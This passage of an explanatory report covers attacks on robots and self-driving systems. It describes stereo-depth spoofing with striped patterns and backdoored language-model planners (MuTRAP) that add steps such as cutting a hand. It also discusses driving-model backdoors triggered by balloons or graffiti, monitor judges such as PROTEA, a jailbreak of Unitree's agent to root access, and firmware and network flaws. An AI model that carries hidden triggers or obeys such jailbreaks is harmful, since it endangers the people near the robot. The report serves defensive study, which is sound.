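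Getting closer doesn't necessarily correct the mistake. At half the distance, both the disparity and the spacing of the stripes double. The correct disparity is then 84 pixels, and an error of one stripe, now 28 pixels, reduces it to 56. The object is 1 metre away, but the calculated distance is 1.5 metres, still 50% too far.

A slow robot would probably still stop in time, only closer to the obstacle than intended, but a car could hit it. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car needs about 14 metres to stop under firm braking. If it starts braking when the calculated distance falls to 15 metres, and that figure is 50% too high, the obstacle is only 10 metres away.

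### The Florida experiments

The University of Florida announced in September 2026 that this weakness affects a range of stereo systems (*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*). Sara Rampazzi's group, working with two Japanese universities, tested several sensors, conventional matching algorithms and AI models that estimate depth. They found the same underlying fault in all of them, which suggests that replacing a conventional algorithm with a trained model doesn't remove it.

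In a test with a real vehicle, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. The autonomous vehicle's perception system judged part of the car to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Unexpected hard braking is dangerous if someone is driving close behind. The researchers say a pattern can also make an obstacle seem further away, which could lead to a collision, but the driving test the university describes produced the opposite error.

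The pattern can cause the error even when it fills only part of the camera's view. Fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error by accident, so a manufacturer has reason to fix the problem even if it doesn't expect attacks.

The announcement omits the success rates, the names of the sensors and models, and the size of the distance errors. It shows that the effect can occur on a real vehicle, but not how often it would occur on the road.

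Small repeated patterns can work, as the Florida researchers say, but earlier work suggests that their design matters. In *DepthVanish*, a simple repeated patch 7 metres away produced a reading of 7.1 metres, which is almost correct. The edges of a small patch don't repeat, so they may help the software find the correct match. The *DepthVanish* researchers therefore had to optimise the spacing within the patch. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) nevertheless identified repeated blocks as one of three features especially good at misleading stereo models, and tested patches on a ground vehicle with cameras 30 centimetres apart.

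An attacker can control a machine's movement by feeding it false distances. In *DoubleStar* (2021), researchers shone two lights at stereo cameras so that the software matched the wrong bright spots and detected obstacles that did not exist. They fooled two commercial cameras and repeatedly made a commercial drone stop suddenly in flight.

### Repairing the depth calculation

Rampazzi's group developed two remedies. For conventional algorithms, they changed the software to recognise repeated patterns and prevent the algorithm from choosing a wrong distance. For AI systems, they modified the models to change how these patterns affect them. They tested the remedies in simulation and with a real vehicle and sensors, but the announcement doesn't include figures for how much the errors fell.

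The group chose not to rely on training models on more examples of bad patterns. That seems right because the images are ambiguous, and when two matches fit equally well, a model needs other information to choose between them.

A third camera, 0.20 metres from the left one, could provide some of it. Together, those two cameras would have an *fB* of 140. An object at 2.0 metres would produce a disparity of 70 pixels, and a slip of one stripe would reduce that to 56 pixels, giving a distance of 2.5 metres. The first pair of cameras allows 2.0 or 3.0 metres and the second allows 2.0 or 2.5, so only the true distance of 2.0 metres fits both.

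Software can also mark a distance as unknown, but then the rest of the robot has to handle the missing reading safely. A controller that treats missing readings as empty space could drive the robot straight into a striped wall. It would be safer to slow down until the robot can measure the distance with another sensor or from a different angle.

### A wrong decision or a wrong measurement

Liu and colleagues classify an attack by the first part of the system that it corrupts, rather than by the damage at the end. On that basis, the sign and the stripes are quite different attacks even if both end in a collision:

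| | Misleading sign | Repeated stripes |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong first | model gives the text authority it shouldn't have | software calculates a wrong distance |
| Needs a model that reads text | yes | no |
| Obstacle avoidance | still has correct distances | has wrong distances if it relies on stereo |
| Direct remedy | limit which text can affect decisions | detect ambiguous matches or measure distance another way |

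The sign changed the model's command to the robot car, but it did not change the distance to the vehicle in front. An independent safety controller with its own distance sensor could therefore have blocked the command to drive forward. Burbano and colleagues warn that a sign can cause physical harm even when the controller is sound. This warning applies to a controller that only carries out commands, but much less to one that also checks for obstacles.

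Obstacle avoidance doesn't correct every bad decision, though. It wouldn't stop a drone from following the wrong car at a safe distance. It might stop a drone from descending onto a person, but it wouldn't redirect it to the other roof.

The planner can still make a sensible decision when stripes distort the robot's distance estimates. If it sends a robot to a door and the software judges a striped barrier to be a metre farther away than it is, obstacle avoidance will use the wrong distance. RoboGuard would not flag such a plan. Altered road surfaces, which researchers have used against the driving system openpilot, also interfere with a vehicle's perception rather than its instructions.

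### What a second kind of sensor repairs

LiDAR and radar measure distance without matching two camera images, so they don't have the stripe problem. The Go2 in the October 2026 experiment, for example, used LiDAR distances to avoid obstacles, so a striped wall would not have disrupted its obstacle avoidance in this way.

A second sensor has to work on a different principle to protect against camera attacks. Stereo vision uses two cameras, but it needs both to calculate a distance. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), researchers put a scratched cover in front of one camera and left the other clean. The calculated depth still changed, because stereo vision has to match the clean image correctly with the other one.

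Other sensors have their own weaknesses. Burbano and colleagues cite attacks that add false points to LiDAR readings. The University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked by heat* (2026) reports that heat sources can make thermal cameras miss real obstacles or detect ones that aren't there, without hacking.

Combining those thermal cameras with ordinary ones did not solve the problem. *Not a Software Bug or Hack* (Parker, 2026) reports that misleading heat reduced a standard score for detecting pedestrians by up to 50 percent in models that used thermal images alone, and by up to 45 percent in models that combined thermal and ordinary images. These are the worst results in particular tests, not typical failure rates. But they suggest that a misleading image can spoil the result when a model merges two images without checking how reliable each one is.

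It is safer to calculate each distance separately and then compare them. The simplest rule is to trust the shorter one:

Z_used = min(Z_stereo, Z_LiDAR).

The robot uses the shorter of its stereo and LiDAR distance readings. If stripes push the stereo reading from 2.0 to 3.0 metres and the LiDAR still measures 2.0, the robot uses 2.0 and stops in time. If they push the stereo reading down to 1.5 metres, the robot uses the false value and brakes too early. The rule prevents collisions but causes more false alarms.

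Suppose each of two sensors misses an obstacle 1 percent of the time and raises a false alarm 1 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same obstacle 0.01 percent of the time, but at least one will raise a false alarm about 2 percent of the time. In practice, the errors are not fully independent, because fog or dirt can affect both sensors at once, and an attacker may target both.

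A robot dog can usually stop and wait when its sensor readings conflict, but a car on a motorway can't brake hard every time this happens. The car therefore benefits from a third measurement that can show which of the other two is wrong, although none of these sensors can determine whether a sign should be trusted.

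## A planner with a hidden trigger: the Binghamton experiments

Unlike a misleading sign, a backdoor attack requires someone to tamper with the model before the robot goes into use. At IROS 2026, a robotics conference, researchers from Binghamton University in New York State presented MuTRAP, a backdoor attack on household robots, and PROTEA, a defence.

### What the attacker supplies

In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) start from a common setup in which one general-purpose language model on a server plans for many robots. Developers adapt the model to a task such as kitchen work by training a small add-on called a soft prompt, a set of numbers that the software combines with every instruction. The attacker is a third party who trains this add-on or supplies its training examples, but can't alter the central model or the robot.

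Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, defends this assumption in Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous*. He points out that many robotics companies don't train their own language models and may use models trained by outside firms with more expertise or computing power.

In the paper, the backdoor is in the add-on and not in the central language model, so a buyer who inspected only the central model would find nothing wrong. Press accounts, including one in Popular Science, instead describe the language model itself as compromised.

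The attacker also has to get the trigger into an instruction once the robot is in use. The published examples are nonsense words, which an ordinary user is unlikely to say by accident, so the attacker would need to speak to the robot, find an accomplice who can, or control an app that passes instructions to it. If the robot takes spoken commands, its speech recognition also has to transcribe the word correctly.

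### Success rates and ordinary performance

The researchers tested seven models with public weights, using descriptions of household activities and matching plans from the VirtualHome simulator. Each model had two triggers, and either one was meant to add three steps to the plan: find a knife, grab it and cut a hand.

| Model | Attack success, by trigger | Ordinary instructions without harmful steps | Household tasks completed, clean add-on | Household tasks completed, backdoored add-on |
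|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 100%, 100% | 99.9% | 53.2% | 56.8% |
| GPT-J-6B | 99.6%, 99.9% | 100% | 32.9% | 44.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 99.9%, 99.9% | 100% | 68.8% | 70.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6%, 99.7% | 99.9% | 45.9% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 97.3%, 98.6% | 99.8% | 49.9% | 52.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6%, 99.6% | 99.8% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 98.8%, 97.6% | 99.4% | – | – |

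The last two columns are averages over six tasks, such as reading a book or turning on a light, whose instructions contained no trigger. For GPT-J with a clean add-on, the paper reports an average of 37.4 percent, but the six results average 32.9 percent.

The attack success rate includes partial credit, so a plan that fetches the knife but leaves out the cut scores two thirds. This makes little difference here, because even at the lowest rate, 97.3 percent, at least 92 percent of the plans must have contained all three steps.

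The backdoor did not lower average performance on ordinary tasks, but results for individual tasks varied widely. With the backdoored add-on, Llama-2's success rate fell from 97 to 62 percent at working on a computer and rose from 5 to 51 percent at watching television. Ordinary variation between training runs may explain much of this, and a buyer would have no clean version to compare with the backdoored one.

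One add-on can also hold several backdoors. In another test, one trigger produced the knife plan and a second made the robot put a cat on a stove and turn the stove on. Each trigger worked 99.1 percent of the time.

The group also demonstrated the attack on a real robot, an arm on a Segway base, with toy fruit, a toy knife and a model hand on a table. When the researchers asked the robot to serve an apple and included a trigger, it put the apple on a cutting board, picked up the knife and used it on the hand. The demonstration has no success rate, but it shows that a robot can carry out such a plan.

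Only the last of the plan's six steps was clearly harmful. The robot could perform it because its function interface accepted "hand" as something to cut. A rule allowing the robot to cut only food would have blocked the plan, even if no one knew about the backdoor.

### How PROTEA judges a plan

Such rules are easy to write for knives, but many harmful plans consist of steps that are harmless on their own. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as a judge. The software first removes objects that the plan doesn't involve from the scene description. The judge then assesses one step at a time, given the current state of the scene and the steps so far. If it approves a step, the software queries a language model again to predict how the step will change the scene, and stores the prediction for the next judgement. If the judge classifies a step as malicious,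 the robot stops.

The researchers' example involves a cardboard box, which a robot may normally throw away:

| Proposed step | What the memory contains | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Put the medicine in the box | the box is empty | allow |
| Pick up the box | the medicine is in the box | allow |
| Put the box in the bin | the medicine is in the box | stop |

A judge that checked only the last step would let the robot throw the medicine away. The method therefore depends on an accurate memory, because if the model fails to record that the medicine went into the box, the last step will look harmless. The method also needs two queries for every approved step, or about 20 for a ten-step plan, which could slow a robot down.

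The researchers had a real robot carry out a plan of this kind, hidden in a coffee-serving task, and the robot threw the medicine away. The demonstration was meant to show the danger, not PROTEA's ability to prevent it.

### Detection and false alarms

To test the judge, Altaweel and colleagues made harmful versions of 750 harmless household plans by inserting steps that would, for example, start a fire or contaminate a drink. In the harder versions, harmless steps separated the harmful ones. They compared PROTEA with a simpler method in which the same model read the whole plan once.

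They report recall, the share of harmful plans that the judge caught, and precision, the share of its alarms that were correct. The false-alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless plans that set off an alarm, follows from these:

false-alarm rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × (harmful plans / harmless plans).

The last column below assumes equal numbers of harmful and harmless plans. In each cell, the first figure is for a single reading and the second for PROTEA.

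| Judge | Harmful plans caught | Correct alarms | Estimated false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0%, 92.4% | 90.2%, 80.7% | 10%, 22% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5%, 85.6% | 96.3%, 75.4% | 3%, 28% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5%, 94.6% | 92.9%, 68.9% | 7%, 43% |

For these three models, PROTEA caught no more attacks than the simpler method and raised many more false alarms. The models flagged steps that were merely wasteful, such as throwing away clean towels, or that looked suspicious on their own, such as walking towards a bin.

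Most alarms would be false in a real home, where attacks are rare. If one plan in a thousand were harmful and the estimated rate held, PROTEA with GPT-4o-mini would raise about 240 false alarms for every attack it caught. Shiqi Zhang, who leads the group, calls the defence "reasonably accurate", which is fair for the test set but overstates how well it would work in everyday use.

PROTEA was more useful with weaker judges. Llama 3.3, Mixtral and Phi-4 caught only 79, 53 and 51 percent of harmful plans in a single reading, and checking step by step raised these rates substantially. It also helped the judges recognise the loss of valuables, such as keys and phones, which was the kind of harm they were worst at recognising. All six models are now old, and newer ones may need less help.

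### Whether the judge could share the flaw

PROTEA assumes that the judge is a "trusted LLM". But even if the judge had the same backdoor as the planner, a trigger word in the user's instruction would reach it only if the planner copied the word into the plan. The judge receives the proposed step, the list of permitted actions, the scene and the earlier steps, but not the instruction. RoboGuard similarly protects its constraint model from the user's wording.

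The MuTRAP backdoor is also in the add-on, so a judge that used the same central model would have the backdoor only if it also used that add-on, as a judge from the same supplier might.

An object used as a trigger is more dangerous because it could appear in the judge's description of the scene. PROTEA's filter would remove an object the plan didn't use, but a backdoored planner could keep it in the description by adding a harmless step that involved it. If the judge then approved everything, its catch rate would fall from over 90 percent to zero.

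Nobody seems to have tested this. Altaweel and colleagues inserted the harmful steps themselves and did not run PROTEA on plans from a MuTRAP planner, although the same group built both.

Using a judge from a different supplier makes a shared backdoor less likely, but the two models may still make the same ordinary mistakes. All six judges were worst at recognising the loss of valuables. For the medicine box, it would help to add a simple program that records what is in each container and forbids throwing away anything on a protected list, because it wouldn't share a language model's weaknesses.

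### Balloons and graffiti as triggers for cars

A trigger object only has to be in front of the camera, so the attacker doesn't need to get a trigger word into an instruction. Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, using two general-purpose models that they asked for driving advice. The attacker is again a third party who supplies the model. The triggers were a traffic cone, a balloon, a football, a rose and a fire hydrant, each meant to make the model recommend either sudden braking or sudden acceleration.

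When the researchers edited the objects into recorded street scenes, the attacks worked 57 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the model, object and action. They also tested 100 real photographs of people with balloons, and the model recommended accelerating for 92 percent of them. These figures count bad recommendations rather than collisions, because no car moved in the tests.

The backdoor hardly changed scores on standard tests, but a long test drive would probably reveal the fault. Even without a balloon in view, one model recommended sudden acceleration in 1.1 percent of pictures, which would be about 40 times an hour if a car queried the model once per second. At the 0.3 percent that the paper gives elsewhere, it would still be about 11 times an hour.

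*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) largely removed this weakness by requiring two triggers at once: graffiti on a wall or barrier, and an instruction translated into another language, for example from English into Chinese. On the larger version of DriveVLM, a driving model, the attack worked 90 percent of the time and never activated by accident in the tests. On the smaller version, it worked 86.7 percent of the time and activated by accident in 0.19 percent of cases.

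The backdoored models also did better than clean ones on most ordinary measures. One of these, BLEU-1, counts how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, so a higher score doesn't mean safer driving. But a buyer who compared only such scores might well prefer a backdoored model.

Requiring two triggers makes the attack harder to discover but also harder to use. An attacker who paints the graffiti still has to influence which language the instruction is given in, or wait for a passenger who uses the right language. A car that always sends its model a fixed English prompt would never supply the second trigger.

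### What a buyer can check

Liu and colleagues recommend checking where the training data came from, whether anyone has altered the model or its add-ons, and whether backdoors persist after further training. They also recommend comparing models and searching for triggers.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, a tool released in April 2026 that is meant to show where a model comes from. Knowing the origin is most useful if the buyer also has reason to trust the supplier.

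A digital signature can show that a file hasn't changed since the supplier released it. It doesn't protect the buyer when the supplier is the attacker, as in MuTRAP, because the backdoored file would have a valid signature. The central model's signature doesn't cover add-ons, so the buyer needs a separate signature for each one.

Behavioural tests can't cover every possible trigger, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows 2.5 billion pairs alone. But the tester may not need to find the exact trigger. When Al Nahian and colleagues gave GPT2-Large 10 triggers, other words set off the attack by accident in 2.5 percent of tests. With 20 triggers, they did so in 1.6 percent. If each test had an independent 1.6 percent chance, adding random words to 300 instructions would expose the backdoor 99 percent of the time. This test is easy to run in a simulator, although fewer wrong words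 might set off a backdoor with fewer triggers, and an attacker could try to prevent such accidents.

Automatic scanners are improving. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research towards a scanner for open-weight language models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20 percent.

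The scanner looks for traces of the trigger in text that the model generates without a prompt. This may not work when the trigger is a topic instead of a fixed phrase. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), only 1 of 512 texts generated this way was related to the hidden topic. Al Nahian and colleagues argue that using many triggers also makes a backdoor harder for scanners to find, but they did not test this.

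A newer method examines the weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. The method worked less well on backdoors designed to evade it. These results are for text models, and a buyer can't assume that the same tools will find a balloon trigger in a driving model or a backdoor in a soft prompt.

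### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Buyers often train a model further on their own data, and this sometimes removes a backdoor. Ni and colleagues found that further training on 3,000 clean driving images could reduce the success rate of their football trigger to almost zero. They consider this impractical for companies that rely on outside models, because it takes about as much work as adapting a clean model. Their view seems too pessimistic, since they took the images from a public collection and a carmaker usually has far more of its own.

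The greater problem is that other backdoors survive further training. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) put backdoors into vision-language-action models and then trained the models further on clean data, as a buyer would. The attacks still worked 91.0 percent of the time in simulation and 79.8 percent on a real robot arm. An earlier attack, BadVLA, worked only 38.8 and 36.6 percent of the time after the same training. The further training left large parts of the models almost unchanged, so the newer backdoors could persist there.

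These success rates mainly measure how often the trigger made the robot fail its task:

ASR = min(1, (1 − S_trigger / C_trigger) × S_normal / C_normal),

where *S* is the backdoored model's success at its tasks, *C* is a clean model's, and the labels show whether the trigger was present. In one set of simulated tasks, the backdoored model succeeded 2.0 percent of the time with the trigger and 95.6 percent without it, while the clean model managed 96.2 and 96.9 percent. The formula gives 96.6 percent. A robot that simply froze would count as a successful attack, so the figure doesn't show how often the robot did what the attacker wanted.

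These backdoors can remain after further training, which matters for open driving models such as Alpamayo, whose licence lets anyone distribute modified versions. A carmaker that starts from a stranger's modified copy can't rely on its own training to remove a backdoor, and would do better to start from NVIDIA's original files.

A robotics company can avoid some of the risk by training its own add-on. The Binghamton group used 5,000 examples to train each one and says a single graphics card is enough. If the examples come from outside, the company can read them first. A simple search for actions its robot should never perform, such as cutting a hand, would find the plans used in MuTRAP.

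## Flaws in the software around the model: Unitree's robot dogs and humanoids

Backdoors, misleading signs and jailbreaks all work through the robot's model, but an attacker who can send commands straight to the motors doesn't need the model. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers found many ways to do this on Unitree's robots. Neither better refusals nor a guardrail around the planner would have stopped most of these attacks.

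The number of known flaws doesn't show that Unitree's robots are less secure than others. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, says in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* that researchers focus on Unitree mainly because its robots are affordable and easy to get.

### Ten flaws in the Go2

The December 2025 study by Huang, Li and colleagues, which tested the Go2's assistant in English and Chinese, also covered the robot's wireless setup, phone app, cloud accounts and hardware ports. The researchers found ten flaws, only one of which involves the language model.

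| What an attacker gains | Flaws | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to pose as Unitree's app | same encryption key for every Go2; opening message that never changes | Bluetooth range |
| Passwords and private data | poorly protected Wi-Fi password; app that accepts a false server | Bluetooth range, or a position on the phone's network |
| Ownership of the robot in Unitree's cloud | weak checks when someone registers a robot; weak checks when someone removes an owner | the robot's serial number, or a captured request |
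| Movement commands | phone app that forwards commands from other apps | malicious app on the owner's phone |
| Control of the robot's computer | default login password; unprotected firmware (the robot's built-in software) | same local network, or a USB cable |
| Unsafe answers from the model | refusals that vary with language | conversation |

An attacker can use one flaw to exploit another. The Wi-Fi password, for example, lets an attacker join the robot's network, where the default login works from any device. According to Huang, Li and colleagues, someone who logs in this way could switch off safety systems. They could do so even if the command that turns off obstacle avoidance were removed from the model's list.

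The firmware flaw requires physical access to the robot, but its effects could last longest. An attacker could install altered software that survives a restart, and the owner would have no reliable way to check whether the robot was still running Unitree's version.

The assistant's weaker refusals in Chinese are the least well supported of the ten flaws. The paper gives one example dialogue and no rates. Huang, Li and colleagues suggest that the same trick could lead to unsafe movement where speech controls the robot. The Penn results make this plausible, but the paper does not demonstrate it.

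Another researcher had published the shared encryption key in July 2025, and a disclosure that September had described the unchanging opening message, so the paper's description of all ten flaws as previously undocumented isn't quite right. The paper doesn't report a response from Unitree or any fixes.

### Six disclosures in fourteen months

Other researchers disclosed six more sets of flaws between September 2025 and October 2026. The table shows the state of the fixes in early December 2026. EDU is Unitree's name for the versions it sells to researchers and developers.

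| Disclosed | Robots | Access needed | Result | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Go2, B2, G1, H1 | Bluetooth range | root access | announced by Unitree, not independently confirmed |
| February 2026 | Go2 | same network | root access after someone presses a button on the remote | original attack failed on a later consumer version; EDU version likely to stay open |
| February 2026 | Go2 | ability to alter programs in the owner's phone app | root access after someone presses a button on the remote | released, according to Unitree; not retested |
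| August 2026 | G1 EDU | same network | root access | patch prepared; fixed version unconfirmed |
| August 2026 | G1 EDU | Bluetooth range and any Unitree account | root access | cloud service fixed; firmware fix reported but not retested |
| October 2026 | Go2 | network connection, no login | attacker's commands run on the robot | no fixed version listed |

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed the September 2025 flaw, which they called UniPwn. It affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. Unitree's robots receive a Wi-Fi network's name and password over Bluetooth. They did not check this text properly, so an attacker could hide commands in it that the robot would run with root access.

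Because the robots used the same encryption keys, a compromised robot could attack any other vulnerable robot within Bluetooth range, allowing malicious software to spread as a worm. A single dog in a home has no other robots to infect, but a warehouse or laboratory may have dozens close together. Makris and Finisterre's published demonstration only restarted a robot. Makris was also concerned about the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who had begun testing a Go2 and did not respond when the researchers tried to warn them.

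Unitree handled this disclosure badly. IEEE Spectrum reports that the researchers first contacted the company in May 2025 and that it stopped replying in July. Nine days after the researchers went public, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

There is some evidence that newer Go2 firmware blocks UniPwn. In *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, Laflamme (2026) says that he and a fellow researcher installed an older version in October 2025 because it let them log in using UniPwn. They would have had little reason to do so if the newest version had still been vulnerable. On the other hand, Posch (2026), in *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs*, shows Benn Jordan running commands on a robot dog through the Wi-Fi password. This demonstration can't establish whether an updated Go2 is still vulnerable, since many owners never install updates.

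### The Go2 flaws of February and October 2026

The Go2 lets owners write simple programs and assign them to buttons on the handheld remote. Olivier Laflamme and his fellow researcher found two ways to abuse this feature. In one, the robot accepted a program from any device on its network. NVD's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, notes that the program ran with root access when someone pressed the button and stayed assigned to it after a restart. An owner could therefore unknowingly set off the attack weeks later by pressing the button.

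The other method was to change a program stored in the owner's Android app. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27510 Detail*, the app sent these programs to the robot without any check that they were unaltered.

The two flaws show why blocking a particular attack isn't enough. The network attack failed when Laflamme tried it on a newer consumer version of the firmware, because Unitree had hidden the message channel the attack used. He found the phone route to the same code that day. The robot would still run an unchecked program with root access, so an attacker only needed another way to deliver one.

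Unitree responded much better this time. It answered the researchers within a day, reproduced both attacks and opened a website for reporting security flaws in November 2025. It released patches in version 1.1.13 on 24 February 2026, three days before the date Laflamme gives for publication. It also began to review more strictly the programs that users upload to its marketplace. In one serious lapse, a private report on the flaws reached someone outside the company, who unknowingly posted it on the social network X before a fix existed.

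The network flaw will probably remain in the EDU version, which Laflamme attributes to the "nature and requirements of that offering". Customers buy this version to program the robot themselves, so Unitree can't close every channel that accepts programs, but it could require a password.

Another Go2 flaw became public in October. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) gives it a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, because an attacker needs no account and could in principle reach the robot over the internet. The attack also requires some ordinary action by the user. The flaw affects versions 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4. Judging by their numbers, these are older than the February release, so owners who had updated may not be affected. OffSeq lists no fixed version. An AI-written note on its page recommends 1.1.11.5, but Unitree would need to confirm that this version fixes the flaw.

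### A way in through the G1's chat component

The G1 is a humanoid that weighs about 40 kilograms. Its chat component accepts uploaded files that give the robot's assistant extra knowledge. Laflamme found that the component didn't properly check where it saved these files. Without prompting the model, an attacker on the robot's network could therefore plant a program that another part of the system would run with root access.

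Training the model to refuse more requests would not have helped, because the flaw was in ordinary code for storing files. But the robot had that code only because it had an assistant. Adding a language model to a robot also adds upload functions, network services and user accounts, any of which can have flaws.

Laflamme's second G1 attack started over Bluetooth. By then, each G1 had its own encryption key instead of one shared by every robot, and Unitree's cloud service was supposed to protect these keys. But according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), the service required only a valid Unitree account and did not check whether the account holder owned the robot. A stranger could therefore obtain a robot's key, then use further flaws in the Wi-Fi setup to gain root access.

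Individual keys still made the damage easier to contain. With UniPwn, a compromised robot already had what it needed to attack its neighbours, whereas a compromised G1 had to get a new key for each neighbour from Unitree's cloud. In July 2026, Unitree blocked this method of spreading by changing its cloud service, without waiting for owners to update their robots. The attack can still work on older firmware if the attacker already has the key or gets into the owner's account.

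Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) reports that Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots. He tested the spread between only two robots, in the same room, so the test showed that spread was possible but not how far it would go in a larger group.

The chat flaw has a higher severity score than the Bluetooth flaw, which press coverage focused on. *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity agency INCIBE, rates the chat flaw 8.7 out of 10. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* rates the Bluetooth flaw 7.7, partly because it is harder to exploit. For a robot on a shared university network, the chat flaw may well have been the greater danger.

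*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Laflamme as warning that an intruder with root access could turn off the G1's collision detection and other safety checks. He doesn't say that he tried this. He was positive about Unitree's response, and the company paid him at least $5,000 for his findings.

Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Unitree released firmware version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it is said to block the Bluetooth attack. Laflamme has not checked the fix.

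### One sentence to the built-in agent

Researchers have also gained root access by persuading the model, which the chat flaw did not involve. In late 2025, Shipei Qu and two colleagues from the security company DARKNAVY presented an attack on Unitree's humanoids at a conference of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker association. Qu reports in *Skynet Starter Kit* that a single spoken or typed sentence jailbroke the robot's built-in language-model agent and led to root access.

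In the Penn attack on the Go2, the misled model could call only the functions on its list. An intruder with root access can do much more, including rewriting that list, the model's instructions and the programs that carry out its commands.

The Penn case also suggested giving the model only the powers that the designer would trust every speaker with. The DARKNAVY attack shows that a designer can't work out the model's powers by reading the function list. *P*(model) has to include everything that the model's output can cause the surrounding software to do, even by mistake. If that software has root access and runs code written by the model, *P*(model) includes root access, even if the list contains only "wave" and "sit".

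A safer agent would treat the model's output as data. The software would check each answer against a fixed list of commands, check any numbers in it, and reject anything that failed. It would also run in an account with few permissions. A successful jailbreak could then still make the robot perform a listed action, such as waving, at the wrong time, but it could not make the software run a new program.

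By itself, the sentence works only for someone who can talk to the robot. Qu and his colleagues combined their findings with a flaw in Unitree's cloud service, which they say let them reach any Unitree robot connected to the internet. They list root access, live camera images and control of the speaker among the results, but not control of movement. Root access would probably provide that too on a robot like the G1, where the computer that Laflamme compromised also runs the motors.

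The attack shows that conversation with the robot could lead to root access. The talk's summary gives no success rate for the sentence and mentions neither a response from Unitree nor a fix, so it is unclear whether the attack still works.

### Demonstrations and attacks in the field

Researchers carried out all these attacks on Unitree robots as demonstrations, mostly on machines they owned or had permission to test. Austin Hackers Anonymous' *CVE-2025-35027*, the record for the UniPwn flaw, lists the flaw's exploitation status as proof of concept, and GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database, does the same for the February network flaw. CraftedSignal's *Unitree G1 EDU Firmware BLE Authentication Bypass and RCE* (2026) notes that the G1 Bluetooth flaw is not in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. OffSeq found no reports of attacks using the October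 flaw.

This is less reassuring than it would be for office computers, which companies often monitor for intruders. Few people check a robot dog for unfamiliar programs. Makris points out that an intruder could copy data from a robot and secretly prevent it from installing new firmware.

Other manufacturers' robots have similar problems. Ghost Robotics sells a robot dog called the Vision 60 to armed forces. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could steer it and change its sensor settings without logging in. INCIBE knew of no fix. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, examined 255 published flaws in robots and found that attackers could exploit 167 of them over a network without a login or any action by the user. Only 127 had a confirmed fix.

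Attacks may become more common as flaws become easier to find. Laflamme spent about three months on the G1, but language models can now do part of such work. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Anthropic's Claude models, given a codebase and no hints, found 11 of 21 known historical bugs, as well as new flaws in macOS and the Linux kernel. Manufacturers can use the same models to find flaws first, but they also have to get the fixes onto robots that people already own, because attackers can still exploit the flaws in any robot that hasn't been updated.

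### How a robot's programs exchange messages

A robot runs many programs at once. For example, separate programs may read the LiDAR, plan a route and move the legs. Many robots connect these programs with ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), a set of software tools that runs on top of an ordinary operating system.

In ROS 2, programs exchange messages through named channels called topics. A route planner might publish a walking speed on a topic called "movement", and the walking controller would subscribe to that topic. Neither program needs to refer to the other, so an engineer can replace the planner without changing the controller.

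ROS 2 usually delivers messages using the Data Distribution Service (DDS), an industry standard. Programs that use DDS announce themselves on the network and find others interested in the same topics, without a central server. Unless the manufacturer has turned on DDS's optional security features, an intruder can connect a laptop to the robot and start sending it messages almost immediately, just as an engineer can.

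Suppose the language-model planner publishes a speed of 0.3 metres per second, and an intruder's laptop publishes 1.5 on the same topic. Without those features, the walking controller cannot reliably identify the planner's message. The intruder's message also bypasses guardrails such as RoboGuard.

Unitree's robots use DDS. In the February network flaw, the Go2 neither verified who had sent a message nor checked whether the sender was allowed to send it, according to GCVE's record. INCIBE describes a similar weakness in the G1, where a program passed messages from the outside network to the robot's internal DDS topics without requiring a login.

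A more careful controller would accept a message *m* only if

verified(*m*) ∧ permitted(sender, topic) ∧ within_limits(*m*).

An unknown laptop fails verification because it can't produce a valid digital signature. A hijacked chat component can prove its identity, but it doesn't have permission to restart system services. A misled planner is allowed to send speed commands, so only the limits on those commands restrain it.

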